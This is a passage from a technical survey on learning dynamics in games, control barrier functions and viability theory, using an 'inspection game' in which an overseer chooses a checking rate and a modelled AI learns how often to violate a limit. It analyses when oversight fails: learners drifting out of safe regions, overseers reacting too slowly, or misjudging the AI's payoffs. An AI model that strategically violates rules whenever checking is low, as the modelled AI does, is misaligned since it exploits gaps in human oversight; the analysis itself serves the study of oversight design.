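Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, find a conserved quantity for all "follow the regularized leader" learners in two-player zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium. The quantity is the sum of one term for each player. Each term changes at a rate equal to the payoff of the player's current strategy minus what their equilibrium strategy would earn against the same opponent. In these games the two rates add up to zero. For softmax learners, the sum is, up to a constant, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of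 the current strategies from the equilibrium, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The inspection game becomes equivalent to a zero-sum game if we multiply the overseer's payoffs by 5 and the AI's by 10. Weighting the two terms by the same factors gives −ln Q.

When the motion is expressed in differences between accumulated payoffs, it preserves volume and the level sets of this quantity are bounded, which together imply Poincaré recurrence. The function therefore keeps these paths away from the equilibrium as well as the edges.

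In zero-sum games without a fully mixed equilibrium, the quantity falls until the learners have abandoned the actions that aren't played in any equilibrium. It then levels off, and the learners can cycle among the remaining actions forever.

In games with many actions we can't read the peaks off a curve, but the conserved quantity still bounds each action's probability. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, cites a result of Piliouras and Shamma that the probability of an action with equilibrium probability p never falls below exp(−H/p), where H is the conserved quantity. This bound can be loose. For the start at (0.2, 0.2), the same reasoning with the weights 5 and 10 only shows that violations stay below 49%, although they never exceed 20%.

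### Finite steps break the certificate

If V strictly decreases on the boundary of a level set, the path stays inside despite small errors in the model. A conserved V has no such safety margin, because any error that consistently pushes it upward, however small, will eventually carry the path out. Learning in finite steps causes this kind of error.

Multiplicative weights is the finite-step version of the replicator equation. In the inspection example, each step adds γ(10y − 1) to the overseer's log odds u and γ(1 − 5x) to the AI's log odds v. In these coordinates

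−ln Q = 5 ln(1 + e^u) − u + 10 ln(1 + e^v) − v.

The function −ln Q is strictly convex, with slope 5x − 1 in the direction of u and 10y − 1 in the direction of v. Its slope in the direction of the learning step is (5x − 1)(10y − 1) + (10y − 1)(1 − 5x) = 0, so the step is tangent to the level curve. Because a strictly convex function lies above its tangents, every step increases −ln Q, whatever the step size, unless the learners are at the equilibrium.

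To leading order, each loop increases −ln Q by 50γ times the area it encloses in the unit square. With γ = 0.01, the first loop from (0.2, 0.2) adds about 0.02, and −ln Q must rise by about 0.80 to reach the unsafe level. Later loops add more because they are wider. By this estimate, violations first exceed 30% after about 23 loops, or close to 20,000 steps, and an observer would see hardly anything wrong during the first ten loops.

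We can still prove safety for a limited time. The second derivatives of −ln Q are at most 1.25 and 2.5, so no step taken inside the safe level set adds more than 6γ² to −ln Q. With γ = 0.01, the learners are safe for at least 1,300 steps from (0.2, 0.2). This bound is much lower than the estimate of 20,000, but it is proven and needs no simulation.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, show that the same thing happens in all zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium. The KL divergence from the equilibrium never falls, and play moves towards the boundary of the strategy space. Their result extends to learners with different or decreasing step sizes, to other regularizers and to networks of more than two players.

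Cheung independently proved the result for multiplicative weights and gave a formula for how much the conserved quantity rises at each step. The rise depends on a variance of the payoffs across a player's actions, and is zero only at an equilibrium. For any threshold above zero, there is a time after which at least one action always has a probability below it, though not necessarily the same action. If the equilibrium is unique and the steps are small, at least two probabilities fall arbitrarily close to zero and recover to a fixed level, infinitely often. In the inspection example, the loops widen towards the edges of the square, so the violation rate eventually exceeds any limit below 1.

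Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, use volumes to reach a related conclusion. Except in trivial games where both players have a dominant strategy, multiplicative weights with a small enough step size expands the volume of any set of starting points exponentially in the space of accumulated payoffs, as long as no probability gets too close to zero. But an accumulated payoff can only change by a limited amount per step, so the volume of the box that contains all the paths grows only polynomially. The set would eventually outgrow the box if its expansion continued, so some path from every such set must approach the boundary, where some probability is close to zero.

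Cheung and Piliouras call this expansion chaos because the distance between some neighbouring paths doubles within O(1/γ²) steps. This is a weak sense of the word, since paths in the inspection example with small steps also spiral outward fairly regularly, and we could estimate quite well when they become unsafe.

In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019), Bailey and Piliouras prove that gradient descent with a fixed step size has vanishing average regret in two-by-two zero-sum games, even though the strategies move away from the equilibrium. Measuring regret would therefore not reveal this movement.

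Finite steps do not always have this effect. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) describes a modified rule that converges to the equilibrium with a fixed step size if the equilibrium is unique and the rule's two parameters are suitably chosen. Near the equilibrium the modified update is a contraction, which gives it the margin that the plain rule lacks. The convergence theorem alone doesn't limit how far the path strays before it converges.

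Another remedy is to shrink the steps over time. In the inspection example, the total increase in −ln Q is at most 6 times the sum of the squared step sizes. If step t has size 0.1/t, the total increase is less than 0.1, so learners that start at (0.2, 0.2) are safe forever. But they learn so slowly that a million steps cover only 1.4 units of learning time, less than a fifth of a loop. Steps proportional to 1/√t are more usual in regret minimization, but their squares add up to infinity. Cheung and Piliouras show that paths can still get close to the boundary with such steps.

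### When payoffs are noisy

Learners usually estimate their payoffs from samples, which adds random errors. If the errors are small and bounded, a region with a strict margin remains safe. Gaussian errors are unbounded, so with a constant step size, each step from a state in a bounded level set leaves the set with probability at least p, where p > 0 is the same for every state. The probability of staying in the set for N steps is then at most (1 − p)^N, which tends to zero as N grows. The path will therefore almost surely leave the set, so no method can prove that it stays there forever. We can still bound the probability that it leaves within a given time.

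The standard tool is the supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value. If V is nonnegative and a supermartingale, then

P(V ever reaches λ) ≤ V₀/λ,

where V₀ is its starting value. To see why, imagine V as a gambler's wealth in games that are fair or unfavourable. If the gambler stops on reaching λ, the expected final wealth is at least λ times the probability of getting there, and it can't exceed V₀. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) calls this Ville's inequality. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025) applies the idea to systems in which each state has several possible successors. If V is at most δ at the start and at least Λ throughout the unsafe set, the probability of ever reaching the unsafe set is below δ/Λ.

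This bound holds for all time without contradicting the argument about Gaussian errors, because persistent noise violates the bound's assumption that V does not increase in expectation. Noise can only increase V at its minimum, so the expected next value there is higher than the present one. The infinite-horizon bound is therefore mainly useful when the noise fades as the learners approach the minimum.

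For persistent noise, we can allow the expected value of V to rise by up to c per step. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) gives the corresponding bound for T steps:

P(V reaches λ within T steps) ≤ (V₀ + cT)/λ.

The bound follows from the previous inequality. After k steps, the allowance for rises over the remaining steps is c(T − k). Adding this to V gives a supermartingale that starts at V₀ + cT and is never below V, so the probability that V reaches λ within T steps is at most (V₀ + cT)/λ. With V₀ = 1, c = 0.01, T = 100 and λ = 20, the bound is (1 + 1)/20, or 10%. With the other values unchanged, from T = 1,900 onward the bound is at least 100% and gives no information.

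*Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) traces this type of bound to Kushner. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) also covers continuous time and designs controllers to meet a chosen failure probability. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses Ville's inequality to bound the probability that a system exceeds its safety limit by more than a given margin.

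In the inspection example, suppose each learner misjudges its payoff advantage by an independent random error with mean 0 and variance 1. Let V be −ln Q minus its minimum, so that V is 0 at the equilibrium, 0.37 at (0.2, 0.2) and 1.16 at the edge of the safe level set. The bound on the second derivatives now gives c = 8γ². About a quarter of this comes from the noise and the rest from the finite steps. With γ = 0.01, the probability of leaving the safe level set within 100 steps is at most 7% from the equilibrium and 38% from (0.2, 0.2).

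The second figure is very pessimistic. Without any noise, the same formula would still give 37%, although the learners would then be certain to stay safe for 1,300 steps. Ville's inequality uses only the expected change in V, so its bound must hold even if V can make rare, enormous jumps. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* uses Freedman's inequality, which also includes the variance and maximum size of each jump. If the errors are +1 or −1 with equal probability, Freedman's inequality lowers the bound from 38% to about 0.4%.

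Shrinking steps also help with noise. With steps of size 0.1/t, the allowances 8γ² add up to about 0.13 over all time. Learners that start at the equilibrium then have at most about an 11% chance of ever leaving the safe level set, even with Gaussian errors, but learning is again extremely slow.

Without such a schedule, noise can drive players toward pure strategies. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* shows that, in its continuous-time model, every player in every finite game almost surely comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy if the noise acts in all directions. For the AI in the inspection example, this could mean violating almost never or almost always. The theorem doesn't determine which comes first, and its bound on the expected waiting time grows extremely fast as the required distance from a pure strategy shrinks.

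The paper has a sharper result for harmonic games, a class that includes the inspection example and all zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium. Without noise, the dynamics in these games conserve a weighted divergence from a fully mixed equilibrium, which is V in the inspection example. Noise makes this divergence drift upward, so it almost surely exceeds every level eventually, and the paper bounds the expected time this takes. If the learners in the inspection example start at the equilibrium, and independent noise of variance 0.01 per unit of time disturbs the accumulated payoff of each action, the bound implies that they leave the safe level set after at most 213 units of time on average. That is enough time for fewer than 30 loops. The proof of safety no longer covers them once they leave, although they may not yet have exceeded the violation limit.

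Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty*, compare such games with strongly monotone games, in which the learners' gradients pull any two joint states together. Some models of competing firms are strongly monotone. In strongly monotone games, V falls strictly when the learners are far from the equilibrium, which offsets the noise. The learners return to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium in finite time on average and spend most of their time there. With a constant step size γ, the radius of this neighbourhood is proportional to √γ.

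In their two simplest examples, two players each choose a real number, and there is an equilibrium at the origin. In the first, noiseless learners circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. With noise of strength σ, the mean squared distance grows by 2σ² per unit of time, and the expected time to get any closer than the starting distance is infinite. In the second, noiseless learners converge. With noise, their long-run distribution is a bell curve around the equilibrium, and the fraction of time they spend further away than r is exp(−r²/σ²). For σ = 0.1 and r = 0.3, this is about 0.012%, but they will still cross that distance infinitely often with probability 1.

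## How can learning rules be changed so that limits hold at every moment?

So far we have taken the learning rules as given and looked for a region that the learners never leave. In the inspection example, finite steps or noise eventually carry the learners out of any safe region of this kind. A designer who can change the rules can instead correct each update just enough to keep the learners within their limits. Engineers already correct the commands of cars and robots this way, and several recent papers apply the main tool for doing so, the control barrier function, to learning.

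### The barrier inequality

Suppose the limit has the form h(x) ≥ 0, where h is a smooth function of the state that is positive inside the permitted region, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a car that must stay at least τ seconds behind the one in front, h could be D − τv, where D is the gap between the cars and v is the speed. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call h a control barrier function if at every state some available input makes

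h' ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In most applications α(h) is a positive constant times h, and the constant also goes by the name α. An input that always satisfies h' ≥ −αh guarantees that

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt),

so h never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above.

On the edge, where h = 0, the inequality is Nagumo's condition that the state must not move outwards. Inside the region, it limits how fast the state may approach the edge. When h is 0.1, h may fall at a rate of up to 0.1 if α = 1, and up to 0.5 if α = 5. A small α therefore slows the system early, while a large α has little effect until the state is close to the edge. Using −h as a Lyapunov function would be much stricter, since h could then never fall, even far from the edge.

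The inequality also applies outside the region, where h is negative, and it requires h to rise there. If noise or a modelling error pushes the system out, it will therefore move back towards the region. The condition is also no stricter than it has to be. Ames and colleagues report that if any control law keeps a compact region invariant, and the gradient of h doesn't vanish on the edge, then h satisfies the definition for some function α.

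The input usually enters the equations of motion linearly, so the inequality is linear in the input too. Finding the permitted input closest to the planned one is then a quadratic program, which means minimising a squared distance under linear constraints. Computers can solve small quadratic programs very quickly. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the method on cruise control and lane keeping.

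### Filtering a learning rule

A learner's update can take the place of the planned command. Allibhoy and Cortés (2022), in *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, did this for a single learner that follows the gradient of its loss, and Allibhoy and Cortés (2023), in *Anytime Solvers for Variational Inequalities*, extended it to games. If F(x) is the direction in which the learners would move by themselves, their corrected velocity v minimises |v − F(x)|² subject to

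∇h_i(x) · v ≥ −αh_i(x) for every limit i.

They call the resulting motion the safe monotone flow. With a single limit, we can write the solution down:

v = F + λ∇h, where λ = max(0, −(∇h · F + αh)/|∇h|²).

If F already satisfies the inequality, λ is zero and F is unchanged. Otherwise, the correction pushes the state directly away from the edge, just hard enough to satisfy the inequality.

In Czechowski and Oliehoek's example, two competing firms change their outputs x₁ and x₂ at rates F₁ = 0.5 − 2x₁ − 0.2x₂ and F₂ = 0.5 − 0.1x₁ − 2x₂. We add a made-up rule that their total output must not exceed 0.4, so h = 0.4 − x₁ − x₂. At x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.15, the firms would raise their outputs at rates of 0.07 and 0.18, or 0.25 in total. With α = 1, the total may rise at a rate of at most 0.05. The program removes the excess of 0.2 in equal parts, which leaves rates of −0.03 and 0.08. Firm 1 has to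 cut its output even though more output would raise its profit. With α = 5, the total may rise at a rate of up to 0.25, so the program changes nothing.

If the permitted region is convex and meets some regularity conditions, the corrected learners come to rest exactly at the solutions of the constrained problem. When each player has its own separate limits and a convex cost, these are the Nash equilibria of the game with those limits. Filters don't always have this property. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) reports that a filter of this type can create new, unwanted resting points that attract the system.

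Convergence requires more than safety does. Allibhoy and Cortés assume that F is strongly monotone, so that any two joint states x and y satisfy

(F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≤ −μ|x − y|² for some μ > 0.

Suppose F also has Lipschitz constant L, the limits are linear, and α exceeds L²/4μ. Then the distance between any two corrected paths shrinks exponentially at a rate of at least μ − L²/4α. For the two firms, μ is 1.85 and L is about 2.15, so α must exceed 0.63. The guaranteed rate is 0.69 at α = 1 and 1.62 at α = 5, compared with 1.85 for firms without the limit. A smaller α makes the learners brake earlier but lowers the guaranteed rate. Safety holds for every positive α, and Allibhoy and Cortés prove that the learners converge even below the threshold, though they don't prove how fast.

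Solving a program at every instant may be too slow, so Allibhoy and Cortés also give a recursive version in which λ itself follows a differential equation:

τλ' = max(−σλ, −∇h · v − αh), with v = F + λ∇h.

λ rises while the velocity breaks the barrier inequality and falls once there is slack, at a relative rate of at most σ/τ. Because τ is small, λ changes much faster than the learners and stays close to the exact solution. But it lags slightly, and the learners can cross a limit during the lag. The guarantee is therefore only "practical safety". For linear limits and strongly monotone F, with α and σ large enough, the learners can be kept within any chosen distance ε of the region the limits allow if τ is small enough and λ starts close enough to its correct value.

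In the two-player example, each player must stay between −1 and 1. With τ = 0.25, some paths of the recursive version briefly go outside these limits, while those of the exact version stay within them. A designer could tighten every limit by ε in advance, but the theorem only shows that a suitable τ exists and doesn't specify how small it must be.

### Projection, logarithmic barriers and finite steps

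Projection is an older way to enforce limits. Inside the region, the learners follow F unchanged, and at the edge they drop any part of F that points outwards. The safe flow approaches this behaviour as α grows, because the inequality then restricts only states very close to the edge. Projection keeps the limits and preserves the correct resting points, but the velocity jumps when a path reaches the edge, and the method isn't defined for states outside the region.

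A logarithmic barrier adds the term −m log h to every player's cost. This term grows without bound as players approach the edge of the region, so they never reach the edge. However, it also pushes on them inside the region, which moves the resting point. In the firms example, total output should settle at 0.4, but with m = 0.001 it settles at about 0.388. Reducing m brings it closer to 0.4, but the push then rises very steeply near the edge.

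Allibhoy and Cortés compare these methods on a convex problem with a single learner:

| Method | Limits hold throughout? | Correct resting point? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Yes | Yes | Velocity jumps at the edge |
| Logarithmic barrier | Yes | No | Resting point moves inwards |
| Quadratic penalty for violations | No | No | Learner can settle outside the limit |
| Saddle-point dynamics | No | Yes | The price of a violation rises only after the violation has begun |
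| Safe gradient flow | Yes | Yes | Needs a quadratic program at every instant |

All of these results are for continuous time. Wang and Fazlyab (2025) point out in *Anytime-Feasible First-Order Optimization via Safe Sequential QCQP* that the safe gradient flow can lose its guarantee when a computer runs it in steps. Suppose a learner must stay inside a disc of radius 1. On the edge, the program may return a velocity along the tangent. A straight step of length s in that direction ends at a distance of √(1 + s²) from the centre, which is outside the disc for every s > 0. Multiplicative weights drifts outwards in the inspection example for the same reason.

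Their remedy is to replace the constraint with

∇h · v ≥ −αh + w|v|²,

which tilts the velocity inwards at the edge, and then to shorten each step until the new state is within the limits and the loss has fallen far enough. This works for a single learner, or for several that share one loss. In a game there is generally no common loss that every step could reduce, so only the test of the limits carries over.

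Linear limits are easier, because a straight line can't curve away from a flat edge. For a step of size γ,

h(x + γv) = h(x) + γ∇h · v ≥ (1 − γα)h(x),

so the learners stay within the limits whenever γ ≤ 1/α. The firms with α = 5 could take steps of up to 0.2.

### Players who share a limit

The safe monotone flow needs somebody who knows every player's update and can correct them all together. In *Safe distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking via control barrier functions*, Meng, Li and Pavel (2026) let the players make the corrections themselves by exchanging messages with their neighbours in a network. Each player minimises its own cost, subject to linear limits on the players' joint actions.

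In such a game, a generalized Nash equilibrium is a joint state in which no player can lower its cost by changing its own action within the limits. There are often many such equilibria. If the two firms produce 0.4 in total, every split in which firm 1 produces between 0.158 and 0.233 is an equilibrium, because both firms want to produce more but neither is allowed to. Meng and colleagues look for the variational equilibrium, in which the limit has the same Lagrange multiplier for every player. For the firms this is x₁ = 0.195 and x₂ = 0.205, where each would gain about 0.070 per extra unit of output.

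Consider one shared resource with capacity C, of which player i uses an amount x_i. We can divide the capacity on paper into shares q_i that add up to C. Player i also has a price λ_i and a running total z_i of its price differences with its neighbours. With every link in the network given weight 1, its rules are

x_i' = F_i(x) − λ_i

z_i' = Σ_j (λ_i − λ_j),

where the sum runs over the neighbours j. The price λ_i is the non-negative number that minimises

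½λ_i² + λ_i[α(q_i − x_i) − F_i(x) + Σ_j(z_i − z_j) + ½Σ_j(λ_i − 2λ_j)].

This program looks opaque, but its optimality conditions have a simple meaning. The price is the lowest one, given the neighbours' prices, for which

x_i' ≤ α(q_i − x_i) + Σ_j[(z_i − z_j) + (λ_i − λ_j)].

Player i's use may therefore grow at a rate of at most α times its own unused share, plus or minus transfers from its neighbours. Each player gives up what another receives, so the transfers cancel when summed over all players. Total use then grows at a rate of at most α times the total unused capacity, which is the barrier inequality for the shared limit.

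Suppose the firms at (0.2, 0.15) each have a share of 0.2, with α = 1 and both z's at zero. The prices are then 0.09 for firm 1 and 0.11 for firm 2. Their outputs change at rates of −0.02 and 0.07, which add up to the permitted 0.05. A central program would have charged both firms 0.10. The running totals z gradually remove such differences.

Meng and colleagues prove three results:

- **Invariance.** From any start within the limits, and for any α > 0, the players never break the limits.
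- **Exact equilibrium.** Where the players come to rest, they are at the variational equilibrium. The z's can stop changing only if all the prices agree, and a price can be positive only if its limit is binding.
- **Convergence.** If F is strongly monotone with constant μ and Lipschitz with constant L, and α > L²/4μ, the players converge to this equilibrium.

The proof of convergence uses a Lyapunov function. If x̄ and z̄ are the values at rest, then V = (α/2)|x − x̄|² + ½|z − z̄|² satisfies

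V' ≤ −(αμ − L²/4)|x − x̄|²,

which is negative away from x̄ exactly when α is above the threshold.

Some of the assumptions are necessary for safety, and others matter only for convergence:

| Assumption | Used for staying within the limits? | Used for convergence? |
|---|---|---|
| The players start within the limits | Yes | Yes |
| The shared limits are linear | Yes | Yes |
| Time is continuous | Yes, but steps of up to 1/α also work | Yes |
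| Every player runs the prescribed rule and exchanges up-to-date prices | Yes | Yes |
| F is strongly monotone and α is above the threshold | No | Yes |

The exception for finite steps follows from the calculation for linear limits if the players solve their programs exactly at each step. Meng and colleagues leave the discrete-time version and nonlinear limits as open problems.

The convergence theorem's most restrictive assumption is strong monotonicity, which means the theorem covers only games in which the learners would have converged even without limits. The invariance result doesn't need this assumption, so the limits also hold in games where learners cycle forever.

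Following the prescribed rule matters more for safety. Suppose both firms produce 0.2, which exactly meets the limit. Their prices are then 0.067 and 0.073, and total output stays constant. If firm 2 reports its price honestly but ignores it when setting its output, the total starts to rise at a rate of 0.073 and immediately breaks the limit. Delays can also cause problems because each price depends on the neighbours' current prices, and the transfers may not cancel if players use outdated ones.

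Meng and colleagues also consider players who see only their neighbours' decisions. Each player estimates everyone's decisions and moves its estimates towards its neighbours' estimates with strength c. Safety again holds for every α > 0, however wrong the estimates are. Errors can make a player misjudge which decision is profitable, but each player still knows its own resource use.

Convergence becomes much harder to guarantee. It requires a large enough c, and the threshold for α depends on both c and the network. For the two firms, the threshold is about 45 even with the best choice of c, compared with 0.63 under full information. With such a large α, the firms hardly slow down until they are almost at the limit, and the bound 1/α shrinks to about 0.02, so they would need to take very small steps. Smaller values of α may work in practice, because the threshold is sufficient but not necessary.

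In a simulation of four companies competing in three markets with limited capacity, a standard primal-dual method, which adjusts prices in response to violations, broke a limit at the start and then came back within it. Both versions of the new method stayed within the limits. An interior-point method, which uses a logarithmic barrier and gradually weakens it, moved away from the equilibrium even when it started exactly there, and only later returned. The market parameters were random and the plots show a single draw, so these comparisons illustrate the theorems, but we can't tell from them how large the differences usually are.

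### The inspection example with a barrier

If both learners in the inspection example ran the prescribed rule, enforcing the limit on violations would only require the AI to keep y' at or below α(0.3 − y). The overseer wouldn't have to do anything. But an AI that reliably restrained itself this way would need little oversight, so it is more useful to assume that the AI follows its replicator equation and the designer controls only the checking rate x.

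Suppose first that the overseer can set x to any value at any time. With h = 0.3 − y, we have h' = −y(1 − y)(1 − 5x), and the barrier inequality becomes

x ≥ (1/5)[1 − α(0.3 − y)/(y(1 − y))].

At y = 0.2 and α = 1, for example, the fraction is 0.1/0.16 = 0.625, so x must be at least 0.375/5 = 0.075. The minimum checking rates for three values of α are:

| Violation rate y | α = 0.2 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
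|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.111 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.147 | 0 |
| 0.28 | 0.196 | 0.180 | 0.101 |
| 0.30 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

At the limit itself, α makes no difference, and the overseer must check 20% of the rounds.

Suppose the overseer would prefer never to check and does only what the filter with α = 1 requires. From y = 0.1, violations rise freely for 0.56 units of time until they reach 16.3%. From then on, the gap to the 30% limit shrinks exponentially but never closes, and checking approaches 20%. The violation rate ends up at almost three times its equilibrium value of 10%. The filter only enforces the limit, so an overseer who wants fewer violations has to choose a stricter limit or a better plan for the filter to correct.

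The filter also relies on a model of the AI, and some errors in that model matter much more than others. If the AI learns twice as fast as the overseer believes, violations approach the limit at up to twice the intended speed. This has the same effect as doubling α, so the limit still holds.

An error about the AI's payoffs is more serious. If the AI loses 3 when caught instead of 4, it gains from violations until the checking rate reaches 25%. An overseer who checks 20% of rounds when violations are at the limit will then see them rise above it. The filter responds with more checking, and if the overseer does only the minimum, violations settle at about 36% with α = 1 and 31% with α = 5. A larger α is more permissive inside the region but corrects more strongly outside it.

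### When checking can change only gradually

In the original game the overseer doesn't choose x afresh at each moment. Its learning rule moves x gradually. Suppose the designer can add a correction u to this rule:

x' = x(1 − x)(10y − 1) + u.

The rate h' depends on x but not on u, so the correction cannot affect it immediately. At x = 0.05 and y = 0.25, h' is −0.14, but the barrier inequality with α = 1 requires at least −0.05, so the quadratic program has no solution.

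Ames and colleagues describe a remedy that applies the inequality twice. Let k = h' + ph for some constant p > 0. The rate k' does depend on u, so the filter can enforce k' ≥ −p₂k for a second constant p₂. If h and k are both non-negative at the start, this keeps k non-negative, which in turn keeps h non-negative. With p = 1, the condition k ≥ 0 is the same bound on x as in the table's column for α = 1. The overseer could act on that bound at once in the table's setting, but here the starting state must already meet it, so an overseer who starts with violations at 20% must already be checking at least 7.5% of the rounds.

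Meng and colleagues use a similar construction for players whose decisions have momentum. Their theorem requires only that the starting decisions be within the limits, but the starting velocities matter too, because a player that starts at a limit and is moving outwards will cross it whatever it does next.

The remedy also assumes that u can be as large as necessary. At x = 0.075 and y = 0.2, where k = 0 for p = 1, the checking rate must rise by at least 0.17 per unit of time. The overseer's learning rule raises it by only 0.07, so u must supply the rest. A larger p allows more starting states because it permits a lower checking rate, but it requires faster action later. Along the curve where k = 0, the fastest rise needed is about 0.33 per unit of time for p = 1 and 1.1 for p = 5.

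For systems with limited inputs, Ames and colleagues suggest choosing a fallback policy and replacing h with the lowest value it would reach if the system followed the fallback from now on. If the overseer's fallback is to leave the replicator rule unchanged, the new permitted region is the area inside the loop that just touches y = 0.3. A fallback that raises the checking rate as fast as the overseer can would make more starting points safe.

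## From which states can safety still be kept?

When the overseer in the inspection example can change its checking rate only gradually, in some states violations are still below the limit but will exceed it whatever the overseer does. Viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began to develop in the 1970s, separates these states from those that the person or program in control can still keep safe. It specifies which actions are possible but assumes nothing about how the controller chooses among them.

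### Many possible velocities

Aubin and Cellina had in mind economies and populations, which must stay within certain limits to survive. Nobody steers these systems towards an optimum or knows their laws of motion exactly. Aubin and Cellina therefore replace the equation x' = f(x) with a differential inclusion, x' ∈ F(x), where F(x) is the set of all velocities possible at x.

Some learning rules also have this form, including best-response dynamics, which Hofbauer and Sigmund include in their survey. Under these dynamics, players move towards a best reply to the others' current strategies. When violations in the inspection example are at exactly 10%, checking and not checking have the same payoff, so every checking rate is a best reply and x may move either way.

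A safe path exists from every point of a closed set K if at least one possible velocity at each point is tangent to K or points into it. If some points fail this test, K may still contain smaller sets that pass it. The union of two such sets can also be kept safe, so there is a largest one, the viability kernel of K, which can be empty. *Cascades for Dynamical Games* (Müllers, 1996) describes the kernel as the set of all starting points from which at least one path stays in K forever. From anywhere else in K, every path eventually leaves K.

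These results require each F(x) to be convex. Suppose an overseer can switch instantly between checking everything and checking nothing, and wants to hold violations at exactly 30%. That takes a checking rate of 20%, which isn't available. But if F is Lipschitz, the Filippov–Ważewski relaxation theorem, which Aubin and Cellina include in their summary of known results, implies that paths that switch quickly between the available velocities can follow any path of the convexified system as closely as we like. The overseer can therefore check everything a fifth of the time, in short bursts. Violations may overshoot 30% slightly, so it should aim a little below that limit.

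### An overseer who reacts slowly

Now suppose the overseer can raise its checking rate x by at most r per unit of time, perhaps because it has to train new inspectors. Müllers handles such limits by making the strategies part of the state and bounding their velocities. The state is then still (x, y), but the overseer chooses x' instead of x. As before, the AI follows its replicator equation, which in terms of the log odds of y, or logit(y), is

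logit(y)' = 1 − 5x.

If x is at least 0.2, the overseer can hold it there and violations never rise. If x is lower, violations rise until checking reaches 0.2, which takes at least (0.2 − x)/r units of time. Over that time logit(y) increases by at least

∫ 5(0.2 − x − rt) dt = 2.5(0.2 − x)²/r,

where t runs from 0 to (0.2 − x)/r. The increase is this small only if the overseer raises its checking rate at full speed. For x below 0.2, a start is therefore viable exactly when

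logit(y) + 2.5(0.2 − x)²/r ≤ logit(0.3).

With no checking and r = 0.05, the second term is 2, so y must start at or below about 5.5%. The highest viable violation rates for some other cases are:

| Initial checking rate x | r = 0.02 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 5.5% | 13.6% |
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 12.2% | 19.6% |
| 0.10 | 10.9% | 20.6% | 25.0% |
| 0.20 or more | 30% | 30% | 30% |

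A state outside the kernel may look harmless. Suppose r = 0.05, there is no checking, and violations are at their equilibrium rate of 10%. Even if the overseer reacts at full speed, violations will pass 30% after 1.7 units of time and peak at about 45%. The table also shows that the kernel depends heavily on r. An overseer who believes that r is 0.1 when it is really 0.05 would accept a start with no checking and 13% violations, from which safety can no longer be kept.

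The kernel also shows which failures were avoidable. Starting from x = 0.01 and y = 0.1, violations rose to 39% under the replicator rule. Any overseer able to raise its checking rate by 0.067 per unit of time could have kept them within the limit from the same starting point.

To see what the overseer must do along the way, let W be the left-hand side of the viability condition. While x is below 0.2,

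W' = (1 − 5x)(1 − x'/r),

so W never falls, and it stays constant only if x' = r. On this part of the kernel's edge, the overseer has exactly one safe choice, which is to raise checking at full speed. Inside the kernel, it can do whatever it likes for the moment.

Müllers studies "heavy" solutions, in which the controls stay constant until they must change to keep the system safe. With r = 0.05, starting from x = 0.1 and y = 0.1, a heavy overseer does nothing for 1.7 units of time, while violations rise to 20.6%. It then raises its checking rate at full speed for 2 units of time, and violations level off at exactly 30%, which leaves no room for error.

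Müllers also ranks two controls by how readily they change. The motivating example is a population model with capital per head as its state. Consumption per head changes first when the limits are at risk of being broken, and the birth rate changes only if that isn't enough. An overseer could rank its options in the same way, for instance by first checking the AI more and suspending it only if that isn't enough.

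### Removing doomed states step by step

Few kernels have a formula like this one. The standard algorithm works in discrete time and starts with K₀, the set of all states that are safe now. It then repeats the step

K_{k+1} = K_k ∩ Pre(K_k),

where Pre(K_k) contains every state from which some action leads into K_k. The first round removes the states from which every action leads straight to an unsafe state. The next round removes the states from which every action leads to an unsafe state or one that the first round removed, and so on. After k rounds, the states that remain are those from which someone can stay safe for k more steps.

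In the inspection example, suppose each step lasts one unit of time and the checking rate can rise steadily by up to 5 percentage points per step. If the overseer starts with no checking, the highest acceptable violation rate is 30% before the first round. It falls to 15.2%, 8.7%, 6.2% and 5.5% over the first four rounds, then stops changing. The final value agrees with the formula because four steps are enough to raise the checking rate from 0 to 20%.

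Stopping the algorithm early is dangerous because the result contains every viable state but also some from which safety can't be kept. After one round, for example, it still includes a start with no checking and 15% violations.

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) proves that these sets shrink to exactly the viability kernel if K₀ is closed, the set of actions is compact and the next state depends continuously on the state and action. The main difficulty is that a state might survive every round but need a different action each time. For each round k, the actions that lead from this state into K_k form a non-empty, compact set. These sets are nested, so they have at least one action in common. This action leads to a state that also survives every round, and the argument repeats from there.

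The theorem also covers random transitions if the safe action leads into the set with probability 1. But it guarantees safety only at the sampled times. A continuous process could cross a limit and return between two samples, so guaranteeing safety at every moment also requires a bound on how far the process can move within each step. This problem doesn't arise in the inspection example, because violations rise throughout any step in which the checking rate stays below 20%.

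### Games against an opponent

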